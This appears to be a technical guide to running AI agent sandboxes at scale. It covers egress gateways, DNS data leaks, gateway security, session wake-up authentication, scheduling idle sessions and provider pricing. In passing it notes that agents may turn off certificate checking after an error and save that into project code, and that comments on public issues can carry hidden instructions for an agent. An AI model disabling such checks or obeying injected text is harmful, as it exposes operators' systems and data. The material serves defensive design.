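Data can also escape through name lookups. Before connecting to a site, a program asks the domain name system (DNS) for the site's address. If it looks up `stolen-data.attacker.example`, the query eventually reaches the attacker's name server, and the data has escaped without any connection to a forbidden site. A name can have about 250 characters, which leaves room for roughly 140 bytes of data. A typical token fits in one lookup, while a 10 MB repository needs about 71,000, which takes 12 minutes at 100 lookups a second.

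The best defence is to let only the gateway make DNS lookups. *Security*, another guide to HTTP Egress Proxy, explains that this gateway looks up a name only after a rule has allowed the request. In the Agent Sandbox project's demonstration, both sandboxes can use DNS, including the one that can't reach GitHub. An operator who copies that set-up should restrict which names the sandboxes can look up.

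Some gateways check host names without decrypting traffic. For example, agentgateway can read the name a program sends when it opens an encrypted connection, then forward the rest unread. This keeps the traffic private, but the gateway can't add a credential or see which account receives the data. Programs have also been able to get around the check on some content delivery networks, which serve many sites from the same machines, by naming one site when connecting and requesting another inside the encrypted connection.

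Coding agents usually need package registries, the public collections developers install libraries from. GitHub offers ready-made groups of domains for Python and JavaScript packages. Anyone can publish to these registries, so a permitted download may contain hostile code, and an attacker can get data out by publishing it. Python's main registry uses different host names for uploads and downloads, so a host allowlist can block publishing. The main JavaScript registry uses the same host for both, so the gateway has to decrypt requests to tell uploads from downloads. A company can avoid this problem by running its own download-only copy of the registry. If the copy holds back new versions for a few days, other people may find a malicious package before the company installs it.

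Decryption can fail because some software rejects the gateway's certificate. AI Agent Assembly instructs operators to add the proxy's certificate authority to the operating system's trusted list. But some programs, including many that run on Java or Node.js, use their own lists, which the operator has to configure separately. Others accept only a particular certificate and can't work through the gateway at all. The operator must either block such a program or let its traffic through without decrypting it, in which case the gateway can't inject keys or apply address rules.

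An agent that gets a certificate error may turn off certificate checking. This does limited harm in the sandbox, because the gateway still checks the outside service. But if the agent saves the setting in the project's code, the company may later run that code on its own servers, where no gateway makes up for the missing check.

Strict allowlists also block legitimate requests. In an example from AI Agent Assembly, the policy blocks a request for a project's README file because GitHub serves it from a host that isn't on the list. The software can test a policy against recorded calls, or against live traffic for a fixed time, before the operator enforces it. This should make the operator less likely to permit everything after the first complaint.

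### The gateway as a target

The gateway can read its tenants' prompts, source code and customer data in decrypted form, and it can use their keys. An attacker would therefore gain more by taking over the gateway than by taking over almost any single sandbox. An attacker who had the private key of the gateway's certificate authority and could intercept a sandbox's traffic could also pose as any website to that sandbox.

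Concentrating secrets in the gateway still seems worth the risk, because the gateway runs fixed software that engineers can review and patch, while a sandbox runs whatever the model writes. But the gateway needs protection in proportion to what it holds, and not every product provides this by default. According to *Credentials & Connections*, HTTP Egress Proxy stores credentials in plain text unless the operator turns on its key vault. An early release of another gateway, *aa-gateway 0.0.1-beta.1*, keeps all placeholders in one list, and any agent can use any of them. Its developers plan to add tenant isolation later. Until then, a hostile tenant on a shared gateway could spend another tenant's money by guessing a placeholder's name, without seeing the key.

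The gateway's location also affects security. Nous Research's proxy runs on the same host as the sandbox. This is reasonable for one person's agent, but on a shared platform, code that escaped onto the host could take the keys. Alibaba Cloud places a forwarding proxy beside each sandbox and sends the traffic on to a separate egress gateway. According to Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway*, Google's outgoing gateway can belong to a different cloud project from the agent, so a company's security team can manage the gateway without giving the agent's developers access to it.

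An operator can also store fewer long-lived secrets. agentgateway's *Cloud provider credentials* describes a gateway that exchanges its own identity for short-lived AWS, Azure and Google Cloud tokens. An attacker who controlled the gateway could still request tokens, but would lose access soon after the operator removed the attacker from the gateway. If the gateway kept a file of permanent keys instead, the operator would have to replace every key.

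One gateway for all tenants is the cheapest arrangement and the easiest to update. But a flaw in its access checks can affect every tenant, and a burst of traffic from one can slow the others. If tenants also share the gateway's outgoing network address, a website may block them all because one sent spam, and a company that opens its firewall to that address for one tenant lets in requests from all the others.

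A separate gateway for each tenant removes these problems but uses more memory. Suppose each gateway needs 100 MB and the operator runs two per tenant, in case one fails. 1,000 tenants then need 2,000 gateways and 200 GB of memory, most of it idle. Stopping the gateways of sleeping tenants would save memory but lengthen the first wake-up. If each fixed group of 20 tenants shares a pair, the operator needs only 100 gateways. Even if each uses twice as much memory, the total is 20 GB, and a break-in exposes at most 20 tenants. Groups again look like the best default, with separate gateways for large tenants or those with especially valuable keys.

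### Who may reach or wake a session

Incoming requests need their own checks, because anyone who can send a message to a session can direct its agent. Agent Substrate's router authenticates callers, but this control was weaker in early versions. *Agent Substrate's Networking Layer is Built on Envoy*, published by Solo.io before version 1.0, noted that the router delivered requests to the right Pod without applying rules to their contents. Solo.io sells gateways that apply such rules.

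A router should finish its checks before it wakes the session, since otherwise a stranger could make the owner pay for a restore. If the caller presents a signed token, the router needs to check its signature, issuer and expiry, and confirm that the issuer meant it for this platform, so that a genuine token for the company's calendar doesn't open its coding agent. The router must then check whether the caller may reach this particular actor.

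Microsoft makes part of that decision even earlier. In its design for agents, a proxy in front of the receiving program checks the caller's certificate against a list while the encrypted connection is being set up. If the caller isn't on the list, the proxy refuses the connection without examining its token or role. This works well between programs, but people usually sign in through a company account. *From an Entra Sign-In to an Agent Session* (Stevens, 2026) traces the path from an employee's sign-in to the agent's session, with a further identity check before the employee can approve sensitive actions.

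Checking a user's rights only when a connection opens is not enough for long connections. Cloudflare's sandboxes can give a browser a live terminal, which may stay open for hours. If a company dismisses an employee who has a terminal open, the terminal keeps working unless the platform closes it or checks the employee's rights again.

An agent in a Cloudflare sandbox can start a development server and give the user a public web address for it. Anyone with the link may be able to open the unfinished site, and some development servers include debugging pages that can run commands. A sleeping Cloudflare sandbox wakes when it receives a request, so even a chat program that fetches the link to display a preview might wake it. These links should require a sign-in, or at least expire quickly.

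Other systems also wake agents. For example, a repository service can send a signed message whenever someone comments on an issue. The router can use the signature to verify only that the service sent the message. On a public project, a stranger may have written the comment and hidden instructions for the agent in it. GitHub Agentic Workflows therefore checks the role and permissions of the person who triggered the event before the agent starts.

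## Packing many idle sessions onto few workers

After a request passes these checks, the session it wakes needs room on a worker. The number of workers an operator needs depends on how long sessions wait, what they wait for, and how much memory they hold while waiting.

### What sessions wait for

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. Waiting for people took up 92.3% of the time the sessions were open, while the model generated text for 3.3% and tools ran for 4.8%. Most of the idle time came from a few sessions that developers had left open for hours or days. Capping each pause at one hour reduced human waiting to 64.3% and raised the share of tool time to 21.2%.

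The waits differ greatly in length. The median wait for a person was 1.4 minutes, and one in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes. A model call typically took 5.7 seconds, and nine in ten finished within 22.2 seconds. Half the tool calls finished within 0.3 seconds, but the 4% that ran for more than a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time.

These developers used the agents mainly for research. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) instead covers 35,037 sessions of a commercially deployed coding agent over 24 hours. In the median session, the model or a tool was working for 20% of the session's lifetime. Most idle intervals lasted between one and ten minutes.

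Agents that run without a person keep their sandboxes much busier. *AgentLens* (2026) compared several agent frameworks and found that waiting for the model took 47–78% of a run, while tools took about 22–43%. In the tasks measured in *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model took 40–45% of the time, tools took 13–24%, and starting the container and the agent took the remaining 31–48%. An operator that deleted idle sandboxes and started new ones from scratch would have to repeat that startup after every pause.

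A waiting sandbox uses almost no processor time but keeps much of its memory. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) traced a coding agent that used 469 MB in one burst of work and still held about 150 MB while it waited for the model. In the benchmarks of *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, the median sandbox's memory use peaked at about 0.8 GB, but one sandbox reached 28 GB while compiling and testing code. A platform should therefore take snapshots between commands, when much of that memory is free again.

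### When suspending pays

Suspending a session with M GiB of memory for an idle period of T seconds saves less than M × T, because the session still occupies memory while the platform saves it (s seconds) and restores it (r seconds). The saving, in GiB-seconds, is

M × (T − s − r)

The operator has to weigh this against the data moved and the delay to the user. To compare all three in the same unit, let c be the GiB-seconds of memory the operator would give up to avoid moving one GiB of data, and v the GiB-seconds it would give up to spare the user one second of delay. If the platform moves D GiB and the user waits w extra seconds, suspending pays when

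M × (T − s − r) > c × D + v × w

Over a 10-gigabit link, saving the 2 GiB session from the earlier resume calculation takes about 1.7 seconds and fully restoring it takes about 2.0 seconds, with 4 GiB moved in total. Suspending the session during a 5-second model call frees 2 × (5 − 3.7) = 2.6 GiB-seconds of memory. If the restore starts only when the answer arrives, the user waits 2 seconds longer. The developers' requests in TraceLab needed 8.8 model calls on average, so the delay would add up to nearly 18 seconds per request. Suspending during a 2-hour human pause moves the same 4 GiB and adds the 2-second wait only once, but frees about 14,400 GiB-seconds.

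With slower software, suspending the session during a model call isn't worthwhile. At E2B's estimate of four seconds per GiB, this 2 GiB session would take eight seconds to save, so the model's answer would arrive before the save finished.

The break-even time lies between the two cases and depends on what the operator thinks a second of delay is worth. Suppose it would hold 1 GiB for a minute to spare the user one second (v = 60), and for five seconds to avoid moving 1 GiB (c = 5). Rearranging the inequality gives

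T = s + r + (c × D + v × w) ÷ M = 3.7 + (20 + 120) ÷ 2 ≈ 74 seconds

By this standard, TraceLab's median human pause of 84 seconds is barely long enough to justify a suspend. If the platform loads only a 150 MB working set before starting, the restore takes 0.42 seconds and the break-even time falls to about 20 seconds. Faster restores therefore shorten the wait for users and make it worthwhile to suspend during shorter pauses.

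The platform doesn't know how long a pause will last, so a simple rule is to suspend a session once it has been idle for the break-even time. In the worst case, the user returns just after that, and the operator has paid for both the idle memory and the suspend, which is twice the cost of the better choice. A 74-second cut-off would also avoid suspending sessions during nearly all model calls.

Bandwidth is another limit. In TraceLab, an average step took 11.5 seconds of model time and 16.8 seconds of tool time. If the platform suspended a 2 GiB session at every model call, each running session would upload 2 GiB every 28 seconds, and a 10-gigabit link could handle only about 16 sessions.

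A platform can still use short waits to free memory if it moves less data or moves it a shorter distance. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* describes a prototype that offloads a coding agent's sandbox once a model call has lasted longer than a fixed threshold, and restores it before the next command. Average memory use fell by a factor of 4.6 and peak use by a factor of 2.1, while tasks took at most 0.5% longer. An operator has to buy enough memory for the peaks, so the peak figure is the better guide to how many more sessions would fit.

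### How often demand exceeds supply

Agent Substrate's demonstration packs about 250 sessions onto 8 workers, each of which can run one active session at a time. CNCF's *Introducing Agent Substrate* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, advertises a similar ratio, more than 30 sessions per worker. Whether 8 workers are enough for 250 sessions depends on how much of the time each session is active.

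Suppose n sessions are each active for a share p of the time, independently of one another. The number active at a given moment then roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = n × p, and the chance that more than k are active is

1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^i ÷ i!, summed over i from 0 to k

For 250 sessions and 8 slots, this gives:

| Share of time each session is active | Average number active | Chance that more than 8 are active |
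|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 5 | 7% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 34% |
| 4.8% | 12 | 84% |

A small error in the estimate of activity can thus turn a pool that rarely fills into one that is often full. The real odds of a full pool are also somewhat higher than those in the table, because sessions that can't get a slot wait for one and prolong the shortage.

The last row uses the share of time that tools ran in TraceLab. With 250 such sessions, an operator would need 24 slots, or about ten sessions per slot, to keep the chance of a shortage near 0.1%. These measurements fit NVIDIA's claim that Agent Substrate achieves ten times the density of standard containers better than they fit a ratio of 30. A ratio of 30 is possible if users have abandoned many of the registered sessions.

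This calculation assumes that the platform suspends sessions during every model call. If it suspends them only while they wait for people, each session needs a slot about 8.1% of the time, and the operator needs about 35 slots instead of 24. The average TraceLab session made about 82 model calls but contained about nine user requests. Suspending at every model call would therefore save about a third of the slots but require about nine times as many suspends. That seems a poor trade for most operators unless suspending adds very little overhead.

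Large pools need proportionally less spare capacity. If 2,500 sessions are each active 2% of the time and share 80 slots, demand exceeds supply less than 0.01% of the time. If the operator splits them into ten groups of 250 with 8 slots each, each group runs short 7% of the time. A single pool with only 60 slots would run short equally often. Separating tenants into groups therefore requires about a third more slots in this example, in addition to any machines left partly empty.

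### Sessions that wake together

The Poisson estimate fails when sessions wake for the same reason. Suppose 100 of the 250 sessions run a one-minute job at nine o'clock every morning. These jobs raise the average session's activity over the day by about 0.03 percentage points, so the table would hardly change. But at nine o'clock, 100 sessions need the same 8 slots, and the last ones start 12 minutes late.

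Working hours have a similar effect. TraceLab's 4.8% includes nights and weekends, when many sessions were open but unused. The 21.2% figure, which caps each pause at an hour, may be closer to the load on a busy afternoon if a platform's users share a time zone. At that rate, 250 sessions would keep 53 slots busy on average.

Other events can wake many sessions at once. When a model provider recovers from an outage, every stalled agent may get its answer within seconds. If a company connects 50 agents to the same repository, each new issue wakes them all.

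Scheduled jobs are the easiest to fix. If the platform spreads the 100 jobs at random over half an hour, an average of 3.3 run at once, and these jobs alone would need more than 8 slots less than 1% of the time. Users who need a job to start at exactly nine o'clock can pay for a reserved slot. The platform can't control when people arrive, but it can add workers before the working day begins instead of waiting for the queue to grow.

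### Reclaiming memory while the agent waits

A platform can also free a session's memory while keeping the session on its host. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) does this for microVMs that contain both the harness and its tools. A helper program in the microVM makes model calls for the harness. If a call lasts longer than a short grace period, the helper freezes the harness and signals the host to write the harness's memory to the host's disk. When the model finishes reasoning, the helper signals the host to reload that memory so it is ready when the answer arrives.

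Tide starts each substantial command in a separate region of memory and discards the region when the command exits. Saving it would waste time, because nobody needs a test run's private memory once the run has finished. Ordinary guest kernels instead mix the harness's data with the tools' data. Since hosts usually manage a microVM's memory in 2 MB blocks, one live page of harness data can prevent the host from releasing a block cleanly.

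Wu and colleagues replayed six recorded tasks with each of three harnesses and compared Tide with Firecracker microVMs that already reported free memory to the host. Tide reduced memory use, measured as memory multiplied by time, by 45.3% with OpenCode, 41.0% with OpenClaude and 34.2% with Codex. The harnesses took 5.1%, 1.1% and 1.9% longer, respectively. The savings were about the same against HyperAlloc, an earlier system that lets the hypervisor take back free guest memory.

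These percentages exclude the memory already in use when each replay began, so the saving on a whole microVM is smaller. They also come from only one recorded run for each task and harness. The tools used little memory in these tests, which suggests that most of the saving came from the idle harness. An operator who keeps the harness outside the sandbox would probably save much less.

Tide requires changes to the guest kernel and Firecracker. It also writes tenants' memory to the host's disk, where the data needs the same encryption as a snapshot.

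### Rebuilding sandboxes instead of keeping them

TenonAgent deletes idle sandboxes when the host runs short of memory and rebuilds them from saved files. In effect, it uses a files-only snapshot. It deletes a sandbox only when this is safe: every command and any process it started must have finished, the conversation must be stored outside the sandbox, and all files the agent needs must be in designated folders. If the agent has left a development server running, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox in memory.

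When plenty of memory is free, TenonAgent normally keeps idle sandboxes, since rebuilding them takes time. As memory runs low, it deletes those that are safe to delete, starting with the largest. It also uses each command and the agent's recent history to predict how much memory the command will need, and delays the command if too little is free. If the prediction is wrong, TenonAgent can withhold processor time from sandboxes whose memory is growing quickly. This slows the growth but doesn't recover memory already in use.

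Zhang and colleagues replayed agent runs on a virtual machine with 8 GiB of memory. A batch of data-science tasks took 7.9 minutes with TenonAgent and 43.4 minutes without any control, mainly because uncontrolled sandboxes ran out of memory or timed out and had to restart. TenonAgent was also about twice as fast as the best fixed limit on the number of agents. With 16 GiB and twice as many processors, its advantage nearly disappeared on one workload (9.3 minutes against 9.6). TenonAgent is therefore most useful to operators who already run their hosts close to full.

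The researchers also report up to 37 times the speed of AgentCgroup, which controls memory for each tool call. That comparison is weak evidence about the approach in general, because AgentCgroup in their set-up slowed any task labelled small once it used more than 400 MB, and some of those tasks needed more.

TenonAgent completed every task in bursts whose individual memory peaks added up to 8.6 times the host's memory. It delayed many commands and the peaks didn't all coincide, so it wasn't running 8.6 hosts' worth of work at once. A harsher test submitted copies of the same task together so that their peaks did coincide. TenonAgent again avoided failures, while the uncontrolled host ran out of memory many times.

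In live runs on software tasks, TenonAgent classified 93.4% of the pauses between commands as safe for a rebuild. It deleted about 397 sandboxes per run, recovering 33.6 GiB of memory. Deleting and rebuilding took 805 seconds, so each sandbox yielded about 87 MiB for a two-second delay. That delay is hard to justify when memory is plentiful, but worthwhile if the alternative is a crash that destroys several minutes of work.

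### Starting sandboxes ahead of need

*SpecBox* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) tried to hide start-up time by preparing sandboxes while the model was still writing. The paper tested agents that used 32 tools, such as a browser and a database, each in its own container. Most containers took two to four seconds to start, and the slowest took almost 20.

SpecBox reads the model's output as it arrives and starts a sandbox as soon as either of two detectors identifies a likely tool. One detector looks for words associated with each tool and needs two matches. The other compares the meaning of the text with descriptions of the tools, which is more accurate but usually needs more text. SpecBox also records which tools tend to follow one another, so it can prepare a document reader while a paper search is still running. It prepares at most one sandbox per step this way, and only if the estimated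 chance of needing it is at least 60%.

Zhang and colleagues used 200 recorded sessions to compare SpecBox with keeping every sandbox running and with starting each one on request. At 20 requests a second, the slowest 1% of sessions took at least 88.7 seconds with SpecBox and 257.2 seconds when sandboxes started on request. Peak memory was 80.6 GiB with every sandbox running, 49.4 GiB with SpecBox and 40.4 GiB when sandboxes started on request. SpecBox therefore used 39% less memory than keeping every sandbox running, although Zhang and colleagues give the reduction as 45.9%. It used 22% more than starting sandboxes on request, partly because it starts some before anyone needs them.

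Some of the improvement came from a cache that returns an earlier result when a new request closely resembles an old one. The published rule checks that the tool is the same and that the requests are similar enough, but doesn't check who made them. A shared platform would need a separate cache for each tenant, because otherwise a tenant could receive the result of another tenant's similar request.

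Predicting sandbox use is easier for a platform that suspends sessions, because the agent will return to the same sandbox and the platform only has to predict when.

### Using signals from the model server

NVIDIA's integration gets that prediction from Dynamo, the company's software for running models on many GPUs. Dynamo reports how long a request will probably wait for the model's first word, and how busy the GPUs are. Agent Substrate uses both figures to decide whether to suspend a session. NVIDIA has published no measurements of how much memory this saves or how often the predictions are wrong.

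NVIDIA's *ThunderAgent Program Scheduler* describes a related Dynamo feature that records whether each agent is waiting for the model or running a tool. When GPU memory runs low, the scheduler pauses agents that have reached a tool call, and later resumes those with the shortest contexts first. If the tool has finished, this pause can give the platform more time to suspend the sandbox.

These signals are available only to operators who run the model themselves. If another company runs it, the platform receives only the text as it streams in. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues measured a median speed of 61 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. To hide a 0.42-second resume, the platform has to start resuming the session about 26 tokens before the end of the answer. A 2-second resume has to start about 120 tokens before the end. The median Codex output was 184 tokens, so the platform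 would have to start about a second after the text starts to arrive.

The platform can also delay the model's response. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) places a proxy between the agent and the model. When a response contains a shell command, the proxy holds back that part until the host has enough free processor time and memory. To the agent, the model only seems slower. Agent Substrate's egress gateway already decrypts model calls when it adds keys, so a platform could hold back commands there in the same way.

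TideSand estimates each command's needs from the highest processor use in the sandbox's last three demanding commands. If that figure is at least half the sandbox's limit, TideSand reserves the whole limit. With an eight-core limit, for example, it reserves three cores if the recent peaks were one, two and three, but all eight if any peak reached four. Reserving the whole limit wastes some capacity but prevents a parallel build from slowing down halfway through.

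When an agent is measuring performance, delaying a command is better than running it slowly. An agent trying to speed up a program may reject a good change because another sandbox was using the processor during the test. In Li and colleagues' experiments, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tasks in a given time as a host that reserved full capacity for every sandbox, while keeping command times close to those on an uncrowded machine.

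### When one tenant wakes everything

Delays that are harmless within one company become unfair when another company causes them. Suppose four tenants share eight slots. Tenant A wakes 200 sessions that each need a slot for 30 seconds, and just afterwards tenant B sends a single request. The outcome depends on how the platform divides the slots:

| Rule | How long B waits | When A's sessions finish |
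|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 12.5 minutes | After 12.5 minutes |
| Tenants take turns | At most 30 seconds | After about 12.5 minutes |
| Two slots for each tenant | Not at all | After 50 minutes |
| One slot reserved for each tenant, four shared | Not at all | After 20 minutes |

Request parking alone gives the first result, or an error if B's request times out while parked. Taking turns seems the best default, since it protects B and barely affects A. Reserved slots make sense for tenants who pay for a guaranteed response time. A strict quota of two slots each defeats the purpose of sharing, because it leaves six idle while A's users wait.

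The platform could shorten B's wait further by suspending one of A's running sessions, but it should let the current command finish first, because suspending a session can drop its open connections.

NVIDIA notes that Kubernetes quotas still apply to worker Pods. An operator can use them to limit the number of workers in each tenant's own pool. But they can't divide a shared pool fairly, because Kubernetes counts Pods and has no record of the actors inside them. Agent Substrate's router or control plane would have to do that, and would need a trustworthy tenant name for each request.

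A fair scheduler should count each tenant's memory and processor time as well as its number of sessions, because sessions differ greatly in size. One that compiles a large program may use 28 GB, as much as 35 sessions with the median peak of 0.8 GB. If jobs run strictly in order of arrival, a large job that doesn't fit holds up small ones that would, but if small jobs always go first, the large one may never run. TenonAgent lets small jobs go ahead while gradually setting aside memory for the oldest large job until it fits. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this with competing tenants, but an operator could use the same method within each tenant's share.

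Even when enough slots are free, waking many sessions at once can overload the disk and the network. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, performance was best when the host started or stopped two sandboxes at a time. Higher limits made the whole batch slower and caused timeouts. The right number will differ on other hardware, but every host needs such a limit, and tenants should take turns for restores as well as for slots. Sandboxes that the platform starts in case they are needed should come last. TenonAgent stops these early starts as soon as memory begins to run low.

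Once sessions are running, they can still slow each other down. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* reports an experiment in which eight sandboxes ran the same installation task on 128 processors. With 16 processors reserved for each sandbox, the task took 54 seconds. When all eight shared the same 128 processors, it took 66 seconds.

If the platform gives every account an equal turn, a hostile customer can also get 100 turns by opening 100 free accounts. The operator can limit the damage by treating all free accounts as a single tenant in the main queue and dividing that tenant's share among them. The attacker can then take turns from other free users, but not from paying customers.

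## What idle and isolation cost

Packing sessions closely saves money only if it lowers the bill, which depends on how the supplier charges. Customers of a hosted service pay listed rates for time, memory and storage. An operator who runs Agent Substrate rents whole machines and spreads their cost over the sessions, but the same formula can be used to calculate costs in both cases.

### The bill for one session

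Suppose a session works for W hours a month and the platform suspends it N times, each time after waiting d hours in case the user comes back. The session then holds its memory for W + N × d hours, and its monthly bill is

bill = p × C + m × M × (W + N × d) + N × S × (u + v) + k × S × A + F ÷ n

The first term is processor time, C hours at price p. The second is M GiB of memory at price m per GiB-hour. The third is the cost of saving a snapshot of S GB at u per GB and restoring it at v per GB. The fourth is storage at k per GB-month, where A is the share of the month that the session spends asleep. F is the monthly cost of spare workers and the control plane, which n sessions share. Hosted services mostly include F in their other prices.

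A pause shorter than d adds only its own length to the bill, and no snapshot.

### What the services charge for

The services differ most in how they count C. E2B charges for the processors a customer has allocated for as long as the sandbox is on, so C = W + N × d (E2B, *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?*). Cloudflare did the same until November 2025, when it switched to charging only for the time the processor is busy (Cloudflare, *New CPU Pricing for Containers and Sandboxes*, 2025). For a one-processor sandbox that runs for an hour at 20% load, the switch cuts the processor charge from 7.2 cents to about 1.4 cents.

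Vercel also charges for processors only when they are busy, but both companies charge for all the memory the customer has reserved, even when the agent is idle. AWS's AgentCore, a hosted service for running agents, charges for memory in use. It reclaims memory that has been idle for 120 seconds, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*. The customer also pays for the sandbox's own overhead.

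AWS charges a baseline rate for Lambda MicroVMs while they are on, plus a charge for any extra processors and memory they use during bursts. It also charges for every gigabyte it saves or restores.

| Service | Date of rates | Processor, per hour | Memory, per GB-hour | Saved state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Undated | $0.0504 while on | $0.0162 allocated | No charge |
| Cloudflare | July 2026 | $0.072 while busy | $0.009 reserved | In the customer's own storage account |
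| Vercel | September 2026 | $0.128 while busy | $0.0212 reserved | $0.08 per GB-month |
| AWS AgentCore (Arm) | December 2026 | $0.1276 while busy | $0.0169 in use | Free during a preview |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs (Arm) | September 2026 | $0.0997 while on | $0.0132 while on | $0.08 per GB-month, plus $0.0038 per GB saved and $0.00155 per GB restored |

Cloudflare charges less per gigabyte of memory than Vercel, but its *Pricing* lists fixed instance sizes, and the smallest with a full processor has 6 GiB. A customer who needs a full processor and 2 GiB therefore pays Cloudflare 5.4 cents an hour for memory, more than the 4.2 cents Vercel charges for 2 GB.

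E2B stores paused sandboxes indefinitely for free, so customers with running sandboxes in effect pay to store everyone else's paused ones. This suits a customer whose users abandon many sessions.

Azure Container Apps Sandboxes work much like E2B. They incur no computing charges while stopped, according to Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes*. Microsoft bills them per second for allocated processors and memory, as it does under its ordinary pay-as-you-go plan, according to *Azure Container Apps pricing*. That plan includes 180,000 free processor-seconds and 360,000 free GiB-seconds each month, a generous allowance for one developer but negligible for a platform with a thousand sessions.

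### One session at five sets of prices

A session with one processor and 2 GiB of memory might work for 30 minutes a day, in 20 bursts of 90 seconds. Suppose the platform waits five minutes before each suspend, as in Cloudflare's example code. If every pause lasts longer than that, the session is on for 30 + 20 × 5 = 130 minutes a day. Over a 30-day month, it works for 15 hours and sits idle but still running for 50.

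At E2B's rates, an hour costs $0.0504 + 2 × $0.0162 = $0.0828. Working time costs $1.24 a month, and waiting time costs $4.14.

The table gives the total monthly bill under four policies, excluding subscriptions, free allowances, network traffic and Cloudflare's separate storage charges. The totals are for a processor that is fully busy during the work and idle otherwise, and a snapshot that takes 2 GB.

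| Service | Always on | Suspended after 5 minutes | Suspended at once | Rebuilt for each burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | $59.62 | $5.38 | $1.24 | $1.66 |
| Cloudflare | $42.14 | $4.79 | $1.94 | $2.58 |
| Vercel | $32.45 | $4.84 | $2.72 | $3.41 |
| AWS AgentCore | $26.25 | $4.11 | $2.42 | $3.23 |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | $90.79 | $14.78 | $8.47 | $4.38 |

Leaving the session on costs between 6 and 11 times as much as suspending it after five minutes. (AgentCore bills until a session ends, so its suspended columns assume that the session ends and its files wait in AWS's session storage.)

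The five-minute delay costs more than the work at E2B, Cloudflare and Lambda MicroVMs. At Vercel it costs a little less, $2.12 compared with $2.56 for the work, because Vercel charges for memory but not for an idle processor.

Nobody can choose the delay perfectly. Anthony (2026), in *Agent sandboxing*, quotes Brandon Royal of Google on a user who goes for coffee and may return in five minutes or five days. Some platforms risk a very short delay. Blaxel suspends a sandbox after 15 seconds without network traffic, according to its article *Why AI agent sandbox bills balloon, and how scale-to-zero fixes it*. At E2B's rates, that would cut this session's bill from $5.38 to $1.45. But a long compile may produce no network traffic, so an operator who copies the setting should check that it can't suspend a busy session.

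On AWS, suspending an idle microVM too soon can lose money. Saving and restoring 2 GB costs 1.07 cents, as much as running the microVM for about five minutes, so suspending it during a shorter pause costs more than leaving it running. The earlier break-even calculation, which weighed memory against the user's time, came to 74 seconds. In the table, 600 suspends a month cost $6.42, while the work itself costs $1.89. Developers in TraceLab typically came back after 1.4 minutes, so with pauses like theirs, waiting five minutes before suspending would avoid most of the snapshots.

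AWS also ends each Lambda MicroVM after eight hours, including time spent suspended, so the customer has to store overnight work somewhere else.

AgentCore's always-on figure of $26.25 assumes that AWS reclaims no memory. If AWS reclaimed everything above the 128 MB billing minimum after two minutes, the bill would fall to under $5, and the user would never wait for a restore. Real programs will keep more than 128 MB, so the true figure is somewhere in between, and a customer would have to measure it.

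### Rebuilding instead of suspending

The last column of the table gives the cost of a sandbox that the platform deletes after each burst and rebuilds for the next. Cloudflare found that starting a sandbox, cloning a small JavaScript library and installing its packages took 30 seconds, while restoring a backup took two seconds.

The extra processor time for rebuilding is cheap. At E2B, where suspending is free, it adds 42 cents a month. On Lambda MicroVMs, rebuilding costs about half as much as suspending because the platform never has to save a snapshot. But the user waits ten minutes a day, or five hours a month, and loses any running programs. Five hours of a developer's time is worth far more than the $4 saved. If nobody is waiting for the agent, rebuilding is the better choice at AWS's prices, provided the agent pushes its work to a repository first.

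Blaxel suggests a quick estimate of the cost of idle time, which is to subtract the working hours from the total hours and multiply by the hourly price. For this session at E2B's rates, that gives 705 × $0.0828 = $58.37, which is about right. At Vercel, an idle hour costs 4.2 cents and a busy hour 17 cents, so using the busy-hour price overestimates the idle cost at $120, nearly four times the entire always-on bill.

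### Renting the machines instead

An operator of Agent Substrate pays for workers whether or not sessions are using them. AWS lists a machine with four Arm processors and 16 GB of memory at $0.1632 an hour, or $117.50 a month. With some memory reserved for the system, the machine has room for about seven 2 GiB sessions.

If 1,000 sessions follow the pattern above at random times of day, an average of 90 are on at once. The operator needs about 120 slots to keep shortages near 0.1%, by the Poisson estimate used earlier. That takes 18 machines, or $2.12 a month for each session. If all 1,000 users work the same eight hours, 271 sessions are on at once and the operator needs 46 machines. Each session's share then rises to $5.41 a month, about the same as E2B's price, unless the operator shuts down most of the machines at night.

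The control plane adds a fixed cost of $353 a month if the router, the main service and the database need three more of these machines. That is 35 cents a session with 1,000 sessions and $8.81 a session with 40. A small company pays more for the control plane than E2B would charge it for everything.

Even in the favourable case, self-hosting costs about $2,600 a month including storage, compared with $5,380 at E2B. The difference wouldn't pay for an engineer to maintain the system. Self-hosting makes sense at a much larger scale, or for companies that can't send their code to someone else's platform.

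### What a stronger sandbox adds

In two tests by projects that Google works on, fewer sandboxes fit on a machine with microVMs than with gVisor. Williams and Linde (2026), in *Do more with less*, ran 61 OpenClaw agents in microVMs and 88 in gVisor on one Google machine before health checks began to fail. At that rate, microVMs would need 44% more machines for the same number of agents. Agent Sandbox tested Chromium browsers on a smaller machine that could move idle memory to a local disk. That machine held 200 browsers in ordinary containers, 160 in gVisor, 50 in Kata with Cloud Hypervisor and 20 in Kata with QEMU.

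The second gap is far wider, partly because a fixed overhead is proportionally larger for a small workload. Google puts the overhead of each Kata Pod at 130 MiB, which adds 6% to a 2 GiB session but more than half to a browser that uses about 225 MiB. Both tests also ran microVMs inside rented virtual machines, which puts microVMs at a disadvantage. An operator with physical servers should expect a smaller difference.

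At E2B's rates, 130 MiB and the quarter of a core that Google also reserves would add 95 cents a month to the $5.38 session, mostly for the core. If the session were always on, they would add $10.55 a month. Suspending idle sessions therefore also reduces the cost of a strong sandbox, because its overhead is billed only while the session runs.

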